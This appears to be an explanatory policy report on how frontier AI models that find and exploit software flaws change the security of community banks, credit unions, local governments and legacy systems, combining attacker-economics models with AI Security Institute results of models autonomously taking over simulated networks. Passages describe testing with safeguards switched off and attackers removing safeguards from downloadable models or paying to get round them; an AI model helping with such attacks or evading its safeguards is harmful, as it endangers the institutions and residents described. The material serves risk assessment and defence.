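# Security of Small Banks, Local Governments and Old Computer Systems Against Attackers Using Frontier AI

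## Small banks, local governments and old systems as targets

Small banks, credit unions and local governments handle money, personal records and essential services on computer systems that they mostly did not write and often cannot change. In a hypothetical town of 5,000 people, one employee looks after the phones and every computer in the town hall. A firm in the nearest city runs the town's firewall, the device that filters traffic between its network and the internet. The water-billing program is fifteen years old, its maker no longer updates it, and replacing it requires a council vote. The small bank across the street has more money but a similar problem. Its accounts and payments run on the systems of a core processor, an outside company that does this work for many small banks, and nobody at the bank can change the processor's code.

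For a long time, a shortage of skilled attackers gave small banks, local governments and old computer systems some protection. That shortage is ending because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now find software flaws and work out how to exploit them faster and more cheaply than nearly any human specialist.

### Which institutions, and how many

An under-resourced institution has valuable money, data or services but too little staff, money or control over its software to follow good security practice. Small organisations are often under-resourced, but not always. A bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City explained why small banks often are in *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks* (Community Banking Connections, 2025). Small banks struggle to match the salaries that large banks offer security specialists.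 They rely on partners and data providers, and attackers use weaknesses in those companies to reach the bank. Large banks also pay for live monitoring and warnings about new threats, which a small bank may have to do without.

Official totals give only an upper limit on the number of under-resourced institutions, because agencies classify institutions by charter and type, not by how secure they are. The federal deposit insurer, the FDIC (2026), counted 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions in the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 3,818 (about 90%) were community banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026). Together, the community banks earned $8.7 billion of the industry's $90.1 billion in profit that quarter. This averages about $2.3 million per community bank and more than $190 million for each of the others. Profits vary widely, but the averages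 give a sense of scale for security costs. A bank needs four or five people to staff one security desk day and night.

Credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, add a similar number. Their federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration, counted 4,250 at the end of March 2026, with 145.8 million members in total (*Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary*, 2026). Only 748 held more than $500 million in assets, which leaves about 3,500 smaller ones.

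Local governments are far more numerous. Silva and Wintemute (2026), in the Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report*, counted 91,438 in America in 2025. These include 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities and 16,184 townships, which provide general services such as policing and roads. The other 52,734 have narrower jobs and consist of 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts for purposes such as water supply or fire protection. Local government is also fragmented in France, which has about a fifth of America's population but roughly 35,000 communes, its lowest tier of local government.

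The United States has about 99,000 community banks, smaller credit unions and local governments combined. That figure includes large governments such as Los Angeles County as well as villages, so the number of under-resourced institutions must be lower, but the difference can't be calculated from these totals.

Special districts are easy to overlook as targets. GovTech's *Louisiana Fire District Sues Cybersecurity Firm After Hack* (2026) reported in June on a lawsuit that the St. George Fire Protection District had brought against a security company in Baton Rouge. Hackers had broken into the district's network and stayed there, waiting to attack later. The lawsuit gives only one side's view of who was at fault, but the intrusion shows that hackers may spend time on even a fire district's network.

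### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of one. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before a patch exists; the name refers to the number of days defenders have had to prepare. Some companies use the term more loosely for any flaw the software's developers did not know about.

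In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security that some firewalls run on. The flaw let an outsider use a network connection to crash any machine running the system. Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers, who fixed it. The company published technical details only of flaws that already had a patch. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

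Until that point a small institution has no part in the process and usually doesn't know about it. After that it has to wait for other companies to act. Suppose the invented town's firewall contains OpenBSD. The manufacturer has to build the fix into its own product, test it and release an update. The firm in the city has to notice the update and fit the town in among its other customers. Then somebody has to choose a time when the town hall can do without the internet, and check afterwards that the billing program still works. The town's one IT employee controls, at most, this last step. Specialists call this work patch management. It involves finding the available patches, deciding which matter most and installing them promptly on every firewall, computer and phone, and it requires somebody with the time to do it.

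When a patch is published, attackers also learn that every machine without it has a particular weakness. How long they need to exploit that weakness is disputed and changing rapidly. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), an article for an association of risk managers, quoted Mark McCreary, a security officer at the law firm Fox Rothschild, who said that exploit timelines had shrunk "from months to hours". McCreary gave no data, and the figure is best read as a practitioner's impression. But if attackers need even a few days, and a patch takes several weeks to get from the manufacturer through the service firm to the town hall, it arrives too late. This chain also has more patches to handle, since McCreary said that Microsoft, Oracle and the security company Palo Alto Networks were issuing many more in response to what Mythos had found.

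A bank's position differs from a town's because, when the flaw is in the core processor's systems, the processor has to install the patch and the bank can only ask whether it has done so. Dortch (2026) identifies this dependence as the central problem in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide*, a piece for the community bankers' trade association. Large banks have their own developers and software teams, but a community bank cannot solve the problem internally. If a supplier is slow to report a weakness, the bank may have too little time to protect its own network. The bank also faces what bankers call "fourth-party risk" from its supplier's own suppliers, with which it has no contract.

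This dependence can also help small banks, because a competent core processor that promptly installs one patch protects all its client banks, including those that would never have installed it themselves. But the same concentration lets attackers reach many organisations through one flaw. In 2023 criminals used a single flaw in MOVEit, a popular file-transfer program, to expose data from more than 2,700 organisations, including several state agencies, according to the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in its report *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity*.

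Some legacy systems will never receive a patch. A legacy system, such as the town's billing program, is old software or hardware still in use that is hard to update or that its maker no longer supports. According to ITIF, many state and local agencies still depend on such systems. They often cannot run modern security software, support current encryption and login methods, or send data to the central tools that monitor a network for intruders. An attack on a legacy system may therefore be easier to carry out and harder to notice. The owner can replace the system, cut it off from the rest of the network, or accept the risk.

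Modern systems can also contain old flaws. OpenBSD is modern and well maintained, but its flaw was 27 years old. Anthropic's model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a tool that many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. A town that replaced all its legacy systems would still have software with undiscovered flaws, but it would be able to receive patches as they were released.

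### What changed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous uses before a wider release. In the meantime, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners it named.

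Mythos was a general-purpose model that Anthropic had withheld, but Dortch described it to community bankers as a "cybersecurity model" that Anthropic had "released" in April. Calling it a cybersecurity model is misleading because Anthropic attributed its skill at cyberattacks to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Other developers who build better programming models can therefore expect those models to have similar abilities, whether or not they want them to.

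Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but the flaws that the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux repaired were real. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, pointed to independent evaluations that also found large advances. The institute's analysts saw the model as the continuation of a trend. Models had shown sophisticated abilities of this kind throughout 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had brought a marked jump in February 2026. If they are right, the April announcement showed the public how far the trend had gone, and small institutions were already exposed before it.

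Officials began with the largest banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called them together to discuss the model, according to Kutler and Weldon. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that banks "of all sizes" were worried about access to it. In June the government used export controls to halt access to two successors, Mythos 5 and the more constrained Fable 5, and lifted the controls at the end of the month. By then, Kutler and Weldon wrote, observers were already comparing a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with Fable 5. By December 2026 the strongest models open to the public were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading developers had stronger unreleased models.

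### Who would use such models

An attacker can ask a frontier model for advice or run it as an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. How much either use helps depends on what the attacker lacked before.

Even before frontier AI, state attackers had most of the skill they needed. ITIF names China, Russia and Iran as the main state adversaries of American local governments, with aims that range from gathering intelligence to keeping hidden access for use in a future crisis. They also attack small targets. In 2024 the Russian group Sandworm attacked water and wastewater plants in Tipton, Indiana, and Muleshoe, Texas, towns of just over 5,000 people each, though the damage was limited. AI will probably help states mainly by letting them attack more places, since experts no longer have to spend hours on each small town.

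Organised criminals usually seek money through ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files so that they can demand payment, often while threatening to publish stolen data. Many rent the software from its developers, and ITIF lists schools, hospitals and municipal agencies among the regular victims. These groups already divide up the work and pay others to do what they cannot. AI lowers the cost of each attempt, which may make it worthwhile to attack organisations that criminals would once have ignored.

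Low-skilled individuals stand to gain most in proportion, because a lack of expertise held them back. Anthropic itself judges that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws have all dropped dramatically. A developer's restrictions also hinder this group most. A state can build its own models or steal someone else's, and a criminal group can pay for a way around the safeguards, but a teenager with a grudge against the school district probably has to use whatever is publicly available. Withholding a model protects against such people only until an openly available model is as capable.

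Reports that attackers are using AI against small communities have begun to appear. In a September article for a municipal finance newspaper, *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning*, Shea (2026) wrote that attackers were using AI to step up their campaigns against cash-strapped Midwestern towns. The use of AI is harder to confirm than the attack itself, because the victim sees the intrusion but seldom the tool behind it.

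That difficulty bears on the two questions that matter to the town and the bank. The first is how much more exposed institutions like these are than they were before frontier AI. The second is what would close the gap between how fast an attacker can now work and how fast one IT employee, waiting on a supplier, can respond.

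## The economics of attacking weak targets

### Why attackers left most of them alone

The hypothetical town has probably been easy to break into for years. Nobody did so, most likely because it was not worth the trouble. Herley (2012) modeled this idea mathematically in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Sending a scam email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who answers takes hours. A far-fetched story about Nigerian millions puts off people who would back out later, so the scammer spends those hours on the most gullible.

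In Herley's model, only some targets are "viable", meaning profitable to attack. Attacking a viable target yields a net gain of G, while attacking any other target costs C and yields nothing. Attacking everyone is profitable only when the viable share of targets is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of targets are viable, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

An attacker who cannot meet that condition has to pick targets by outward signs, which are unreliable. Herley gives the example of a population of 200 million in which one person in 100,000 is viable and a success pays 100 times what a failure costs. Shown one viable and one non-viable person, the attacker can tell which is which 90% of the time. The attacker profits most by attacking 80 of the 2,000 viable people. The other 1,920 escape because reaching them would mean wasting effort on too many people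 who yield nothing.

Herley modelled individuals, and his percentages don't apply to institutions. Banks publish their accounts, for example, so an attacker can judge which banks are worth attacking more accurately than which individuals are. But the model explains how an institution can be vulnerable for years without becoming a victim.

Rarely used software had a similar protection. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. Breaking a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore concentrated on popular software even though it was better defended, and had little reason to study a billing program used by a few hundred towns.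 *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents reduce these fixed costs and so expose a lot of neglected software that was previously unprofitable to attack.

The AI's mistakes do little to reduce an attacker's profits. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. In May 2025 they judged models to be worse than human experts at finding flaws, and expected the harm to come from scale rather than skill. Mythos has since made that judgement out of date.

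### What a cheaper attempt changes

A stylised example shows how much the cost of an attempt matters. All its figures are invented. An attack pays, on average, if

p(V − k) > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the prize, k is the cost of collecting it and c is the cost of trying. The attacker pays c every time but k only after a successful break-in. This is Herley's condition with the cost of collection shown separately. Rearranged, it says that the prize must be larger than k + c/p.

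Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds 2% of the time, and collecting the money after a success costs another $50,000. The attacker needs 50 attempts per success on average, which cost $250,000, so only prizes above $300,000 are worth pursuing. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, the 50 attempts cost $25,000 and the break-even prize falls to $75,000. Every institution that would yield between $75,000 and $300,000 is then worth attacking, even though its security has not changed.

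Better defences push the break-even prize back up. If they cut the chance of success to 0.5%, the attacker needs 200 attempts and a prize of $150,000 to break even. The table also includes a case where the defender makes the money harder to collect.

| Smallest prize worth attacking | Attempt costs $5,000 | Attempt costs $500 | Attempt costs almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, k = $50,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 | about $50,000 |
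| p = 0.5%, k = $50,000 | $1,050,000 | $150,000 | about $50,000 |
| p = 2%, k = $150,000 | $400,000 | $175,000 | about $150,000 |

When an attempt costs $5,000, cutting p, the chance of success, to a quarter of its value adds $750,000 to the break-even prize. The same cut adds only $75,000 when an attempt costs $500, and almost nothing when attempts are nearly free. At that point, strong defences still stop three quarters of the break-ins that would otherwise have succeeded, but they do little to discourage attempts. Adding $100,000 to k, the cost of collecting the money, raises the break-even prize by $100,000 whatever an attempt costs. Measures that make money hard to collect, such as a bank's checks on large outgoing transfers, therefore continue to deter attackers as attacks get cheaper.

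The real value of c is uncertain. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that the computing for a full attack costs between $50 and $10,000, depending on the model. This estimate excludes the attacker's time, and the cheapest models presumably succeed less often, which lowers p.

### When both sides invest

The example assumes that the attacker improves and the defender does not. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens when both put in more effort. In their model, a system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws the attacker can still use is A × (N − D)/N.

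Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a system with ten flaws. If each finds one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if the defender finds all ten. Added investment on both sides therefore favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one along half of it, because the attacker can go round the shorter one.

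The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender. They thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous, but they expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run, provided defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers created new ones.

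All of this depends on the defender's effort rising along with the attacker's. If the defender keeps finding one flaw out of ten while the attacker goes from finding one to finding all ten, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises from 0.9 to 9. The hypothetical town may be even worse off, because the model counts only flaws that no defender has found. The model treats a flaw as closed once OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed it, but the town's firewall still has the flaw until somebody installs the update.

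The model also formalises a common saying about computer security, that a defender must cover every route while an attacker needs only one. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude from this asymmetry that cheaper tools can favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI at the same pace. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that the strongest AI needs a great deal of computing power, so defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while an attacker can afford to use it on one part of them.

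The saying is true of getting in, but much less true of what follows. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the defender's advantages that attackers must penetrate all the defences and that attacks take time. An intruder who has got past the town's firewall may still need to reach the billing program and copy or lock its files without being noticed. A defender with several barriers and somebody watching has several chances to stop this, most of which are lost if all the town's computers share one unmonitored network.

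### Organisations that do not keep up

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call an organisation "trailing-edge" if it runs old software, has few security staff and patches slowly. Such an organisation can be large, and the paper's longest example is the credit-reporting agency Equifax. Murphy and Stone consider it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more at a company like Google, which spends heavily on defence. They think the question hardly matters for trailing-edge organisations, because these do not invest in keeping up with attackers.

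In their account, such organisations got by before AI because attacks needed skilled people at most stages, too few people had the skills, and some of those who did feared prison. They argue that AI loosens each of these limits. Attacks cost less because an attacker can hand much of the work to an AI system and pursue many targets at once, for example after a flaw turns up in a widely used product. The number of attackers also grows, since a model can coach people who lack the basic computer science that an attack used to require.

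These two effects multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the growth in attacks by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, then comparing the result with the same figure without AI. Twice as many attackers each making five times as many attempts would mean ten times as many attacks. In one espionage scenario, however, the paper's model predicted fewer attacks with the AI of the time than without it.

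To find out who was behind an attack, investigators look for reused code, working hours, file names and an obvious beneficiary. Murphy and Stone expect AI to obscure these clues by writing new code and working at all hours, and they expect more people to attempt attacks as a result. They offer no measurements to support this, and they accept that investigators will develop new methods in time. Their argument is stronger for models that people can download and run themselves, because an attacker who rents a commercial model may leave records with the company that runs it.

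AI also lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner after it is announced. Public notices describe a flaw so that owners know whether they need the patch. These notices used to give too little detail for most attackers, who often waited for a researcher to publish a working demonstration. That delay gave slow owners more time to patch. While building a test of AI hacking skills, one of the two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only the public notices, the software's change records and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now far out of date. Attackers can also use a patch to find similar flaws nearby. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in its file-sharing product SharePoint, Chinese state attackers began using a similar one that had no patch.

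Faster attackers also make it more dangerous to wait for a supplier's fix. Murphy and Stone recall Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in software that encrypts internet traffic. Web server operators quickly installed the simple fix, but customers whose firewall managers or industrial control systems contained the same software waited weeks for it, or never received it if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

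Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to adopt defensive AI slowly. AI can already help write fixes, but a shortage of fixes was not the main problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, says that 96.9% of the flaws it reported to developers were fixed before its deadline for publishing them. AI could help a small institution more by keeping a list of all its equipment and watching its network for intruders. But somebody has to fit these tools to each organisation's mix of old and new systems and pay to keep them running.

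Waiting for an attack before spending money is therefore riskier than it used to be. Modernising old systems can take years, and if many organisations suffer attacks at once, they will all compete for the same small pool of specialists.

Murphy and Stone describe a mechanism but do not estimate how many more attacks it will cause. They assumed that AI would keep improving and that attackers would get hold of models that would help them. AI has kept improving since August 2025. Whether attackers can get such models depends on safeguards and on how capable openly available models are. The argument probably fits towns better than community banks, because examiners inspect a bank's security and can demand improvements.

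### Who bears the cost of weak security

Spending little on security can be a reasonable gamble for an institution, either because it expects attackers to overlook it or because other people will bear much of the loss. Economists call the cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers on the internet to air pollution, since the computers' owners do not bear the full consequences.

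Anderson and Moore's best-known example comes from banking. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that their staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Moore and Anderson (2011) note a similar temptation in online banking, where the bank saves on branches while customers bear part of the cost of fraud.

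Local governments face a similar problem. If thieves copy a town's tax records, the residents have to deal with the resulting identity fraud, and they cannot switch to another town's services. The harm can also spread well beyond the victim's customers. Murphy and Stone cite the 2021 attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of petrol across the American South.

Institutions also have too little reason to look for flaws in the software they share. A bank that searches for flaws pays the whole cost, but every other user benefits too, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect too little searching and disclosure. Institutions cannot easily solve this by buying safer software, because they can seldom tell which product is safer. A town council comparing two billing programs, for example, can see their prices and features but not their flaws. Anderson and Moore liken software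 to used cars, because buyers who cannot recognise quality will not pay extra for it, which leaves sellers little reason to provide it.

Connected institutions also depend on each other's efforts. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the laziest family determines how safe everyone is. Varian analyzes this "weakest-link" case in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Nobody gains by doing more than the member who does least, so everyone settles at the level of effort chosen by the member with the least to gain from security relative to its cost. If members' costs differ, the system tends to become less reliable as more members join.

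In Varian's model, members who are all alike voluntarily choose the level of effort that is best for the group, so any shortfall comes from differences between them. For example, a county network might connect a city with a large security team to a town with one IT employee. If an intruder can enter through either, extra spending by the city achieves little, and a grant to the town may do more for both.

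Client banks can safely leave patching shared systems to their core processor, as long as it has enough incentive to do the job well.

Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Each side weighs the cost of effort against what it stands to gain. If that cost is lower relative to the stakes for the defender than for the attacker, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make its full effort and the attacks continue anyway. AI that lowers the attacker's costs could move an institution from the first outcome to the second without warning, because a record free of attacks would have looked like proof that its modest security budget was sufficient.

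### Objections to the argument

The hard part of cybercrime may be collecting the money rather than breaking in. Herley observed that thieves can steal millions of bank passwords, but that emptying the accounts requires recruiting and managing "mules", people who pass the stolen money on. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. If collection is the bottleneck, cheaper break-ins will produce fewer new crimes than Murphy and Stone fear.

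In the stylised example, this objection applies to any institution whose prize is smaller than k, the cost of collecting it. That may cover many small special districts, but a community bank can hold far more than k. AI may also reduce k. Tailoring an extortion demand to a particular victim used to take a lot of human work, which is one reason criminals relied on generic ransomware, according to Carlini and colleagues. A state or vandal that wants disruption doesn't need to collect anything, so k doesn't deter it. WannaCry did enormous damage while earning very little.

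Defenders also have AI, and they control the systems that attackers have to get through. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more than attackers by using AI to impose delays and obstacles, though it calls this far from guaranteed. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), however, each dollar spent on defensive AI buys less protection as attackers direct their own AI against it.

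Even if software makers benefit more than attackers, each patch they release also gives the public clues about flaws in machines that haven't installed it. A faster flow of patches could therefore make new software safer but leave organizations that are slow to install them less safe for a time.

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that fear of retaliation, rather than lack of capacity, may hold some attackers back, and concludes that automating one part of an attack might not lead to many more successful attacks. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows. Attackers also cannot reliably foresee how much damage they will do. The group blamed for the Colonial Pipeline attack, for example, later said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

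Fear of retaliation may also steer criminals towards small institutions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that an attack on infrastructure shared across the financial system invites priority attention from the police and retaliation from states. A criminal who wants money without that attention does better by spreading attacks over many weak targets. The paper makes an exception for states preparing to cause disruption, which care little about cost and would attack the shared systems.

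AI could also draw criminals away from small victims by making larger ones easier to attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this "target uplift" and examines it for ransomware groups. When skilled labour was scarce, a group that moved on to larger companies had to neglect smaller ones, but with AI agents doing more of the work, it can attack both.

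## What controlled tests show about AI attacks on weakly defended networks

The cost of an attack and its chance of success help determine whether a small institution is worth attacking. Criminals don't publish these figures, so the best substitutes come from tests in which researchers let AI models attack computers set up for the purpose. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has measured models' hacking skills since 2023.

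### Single exercises and simulated networks

In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, testers plant a flaw in a system and hide a piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the flaw should be able to read it. These exercises are easy to score and to sort by difficulty. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described a suite of 96 exercises in four tiers of difficulty. The lowest tier suits people with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts. The highest requires at least ten years' experience.

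Each exercise tests only one skill, whereas an intruder in a real company has to link dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticised such exercises for being unrealistic and for poorly representing the monitoring that real defenders use. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence skills. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover getting in from outside.

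### Results from April to December 2026

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level exercise. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues cites the same evaluation but puts the rate at 68.6%. The bulletin takes its graph from a later AISI report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is probably the source of the lower number. AISI's 73% is the figure to use except when comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The bulletin's 71.4% for GPT-5.5 should be compared with 68.6%, because the two appear together. Comparing it with 73% would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The difference between 68.6% and 73% hardly matters for a town or a small bank.

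The exercises soon became too easy to measure the best models. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest exercises, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more. The institute also tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

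The ranges had further to go. The table gives the institute's results in order of publication.

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Runs that ended in full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
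| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. With so few attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version's improvement from three successes to six could be luck.

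Cooling Tower centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as water plants. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but the newer version got through. The April attempt was not a good test of Mythos Preview's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Luck cannot explain the December results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers had missed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the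 design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that it had nearly completed The Last Ones. Zero Energy was therefore a much harder test, and two newer models passed it within eight months of the first success on the easier one.

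The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra more access than the designers had intended. Its perfect record may therefore overstate how reliably it would beat the network as designed. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 also leaves out runs that did not finish.

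Tests by the AI security company Irregular on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the lower three categories. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to how well a model will do.

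### What an attempt costs

The BIS estimate of $50 to $10,000 per attack is based on what AI companies charge per token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Aldasoro and colleagues assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the amount the institute allowed for each run on The Last Ones, and multiply this by each model's price in July 2026. An attack using Mythos Preview would cost between $5,000 and $10,000, depending on how much of the text is input and how much is output, which is more expensive. Other frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would cost about a fifth as much. The cheapest models, such as Grok or DeepSeek, can cost as little as $50 to $100.

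AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost it roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than the $1,000 to $2,000 that the BIS method gives for the newer Opus 4.8. The most likely explanation is a discount that the BIS method does not appear to include. An AI agent resends its whole record of the work to the model at each step, and developers charge much less for text that their machines have just processed. The median of $168 in December, for a harder network, also suggests that the BIS figures for the leading models are too high.

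Both sets of figures are costs per attempt, not per success. If an attempt with Mythos Preview cost $5,000 to $10,000 and three in ten succeeded, each success cost about $17,000 to $33,000. The cost per success cannot be calculated for the cheapest models. The institute paid an estimated $1.19 per run for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at $46 per run, matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. The low end of the BIS range is therefore the price of 100 million tokens from a model that may not be able to complete an attack on a network like this one.

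GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so each success cost about $168. In the earlier hypothetical example for the break-even model, collecting the money cost $50,000, about 300 times as much. The $168 covers only computing. An attacker also has to get into the network and either get around the developer's safeguards or use a model without any.

Downloadable models offer the second option, because anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. AISI found in July that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If that gap held, they would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The institute warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

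### How far the results carry over to a small institution

AISI concluded from its April result that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

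That is a serious limitation for a large bank whose security desk is staffed around the clock, but the hypothetical town's hall is in much the same situation at night. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run that began when the office closed at 5 p.m. on Friday would end before 8:30 a.m. on Saturday. Even GPT-6 Astra's slower median run would fit into the weekend. The attack might well set off an alert, but the town's only IT employee would not read it until Monday. Zero Energy also followed many recommended security practices, unlike most towns. Community banks fall between large banks and the town, since some pay an outside firm to monitor their networks.

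The model's 12 successes in 12 attempts do not measure the chance that an attack on a given town would succeed, because the institute ran the same model against the same network each time. The result shows that the model reliably beats that network, but testing one network gives little evidence of how success would vary across thousands of different ones.

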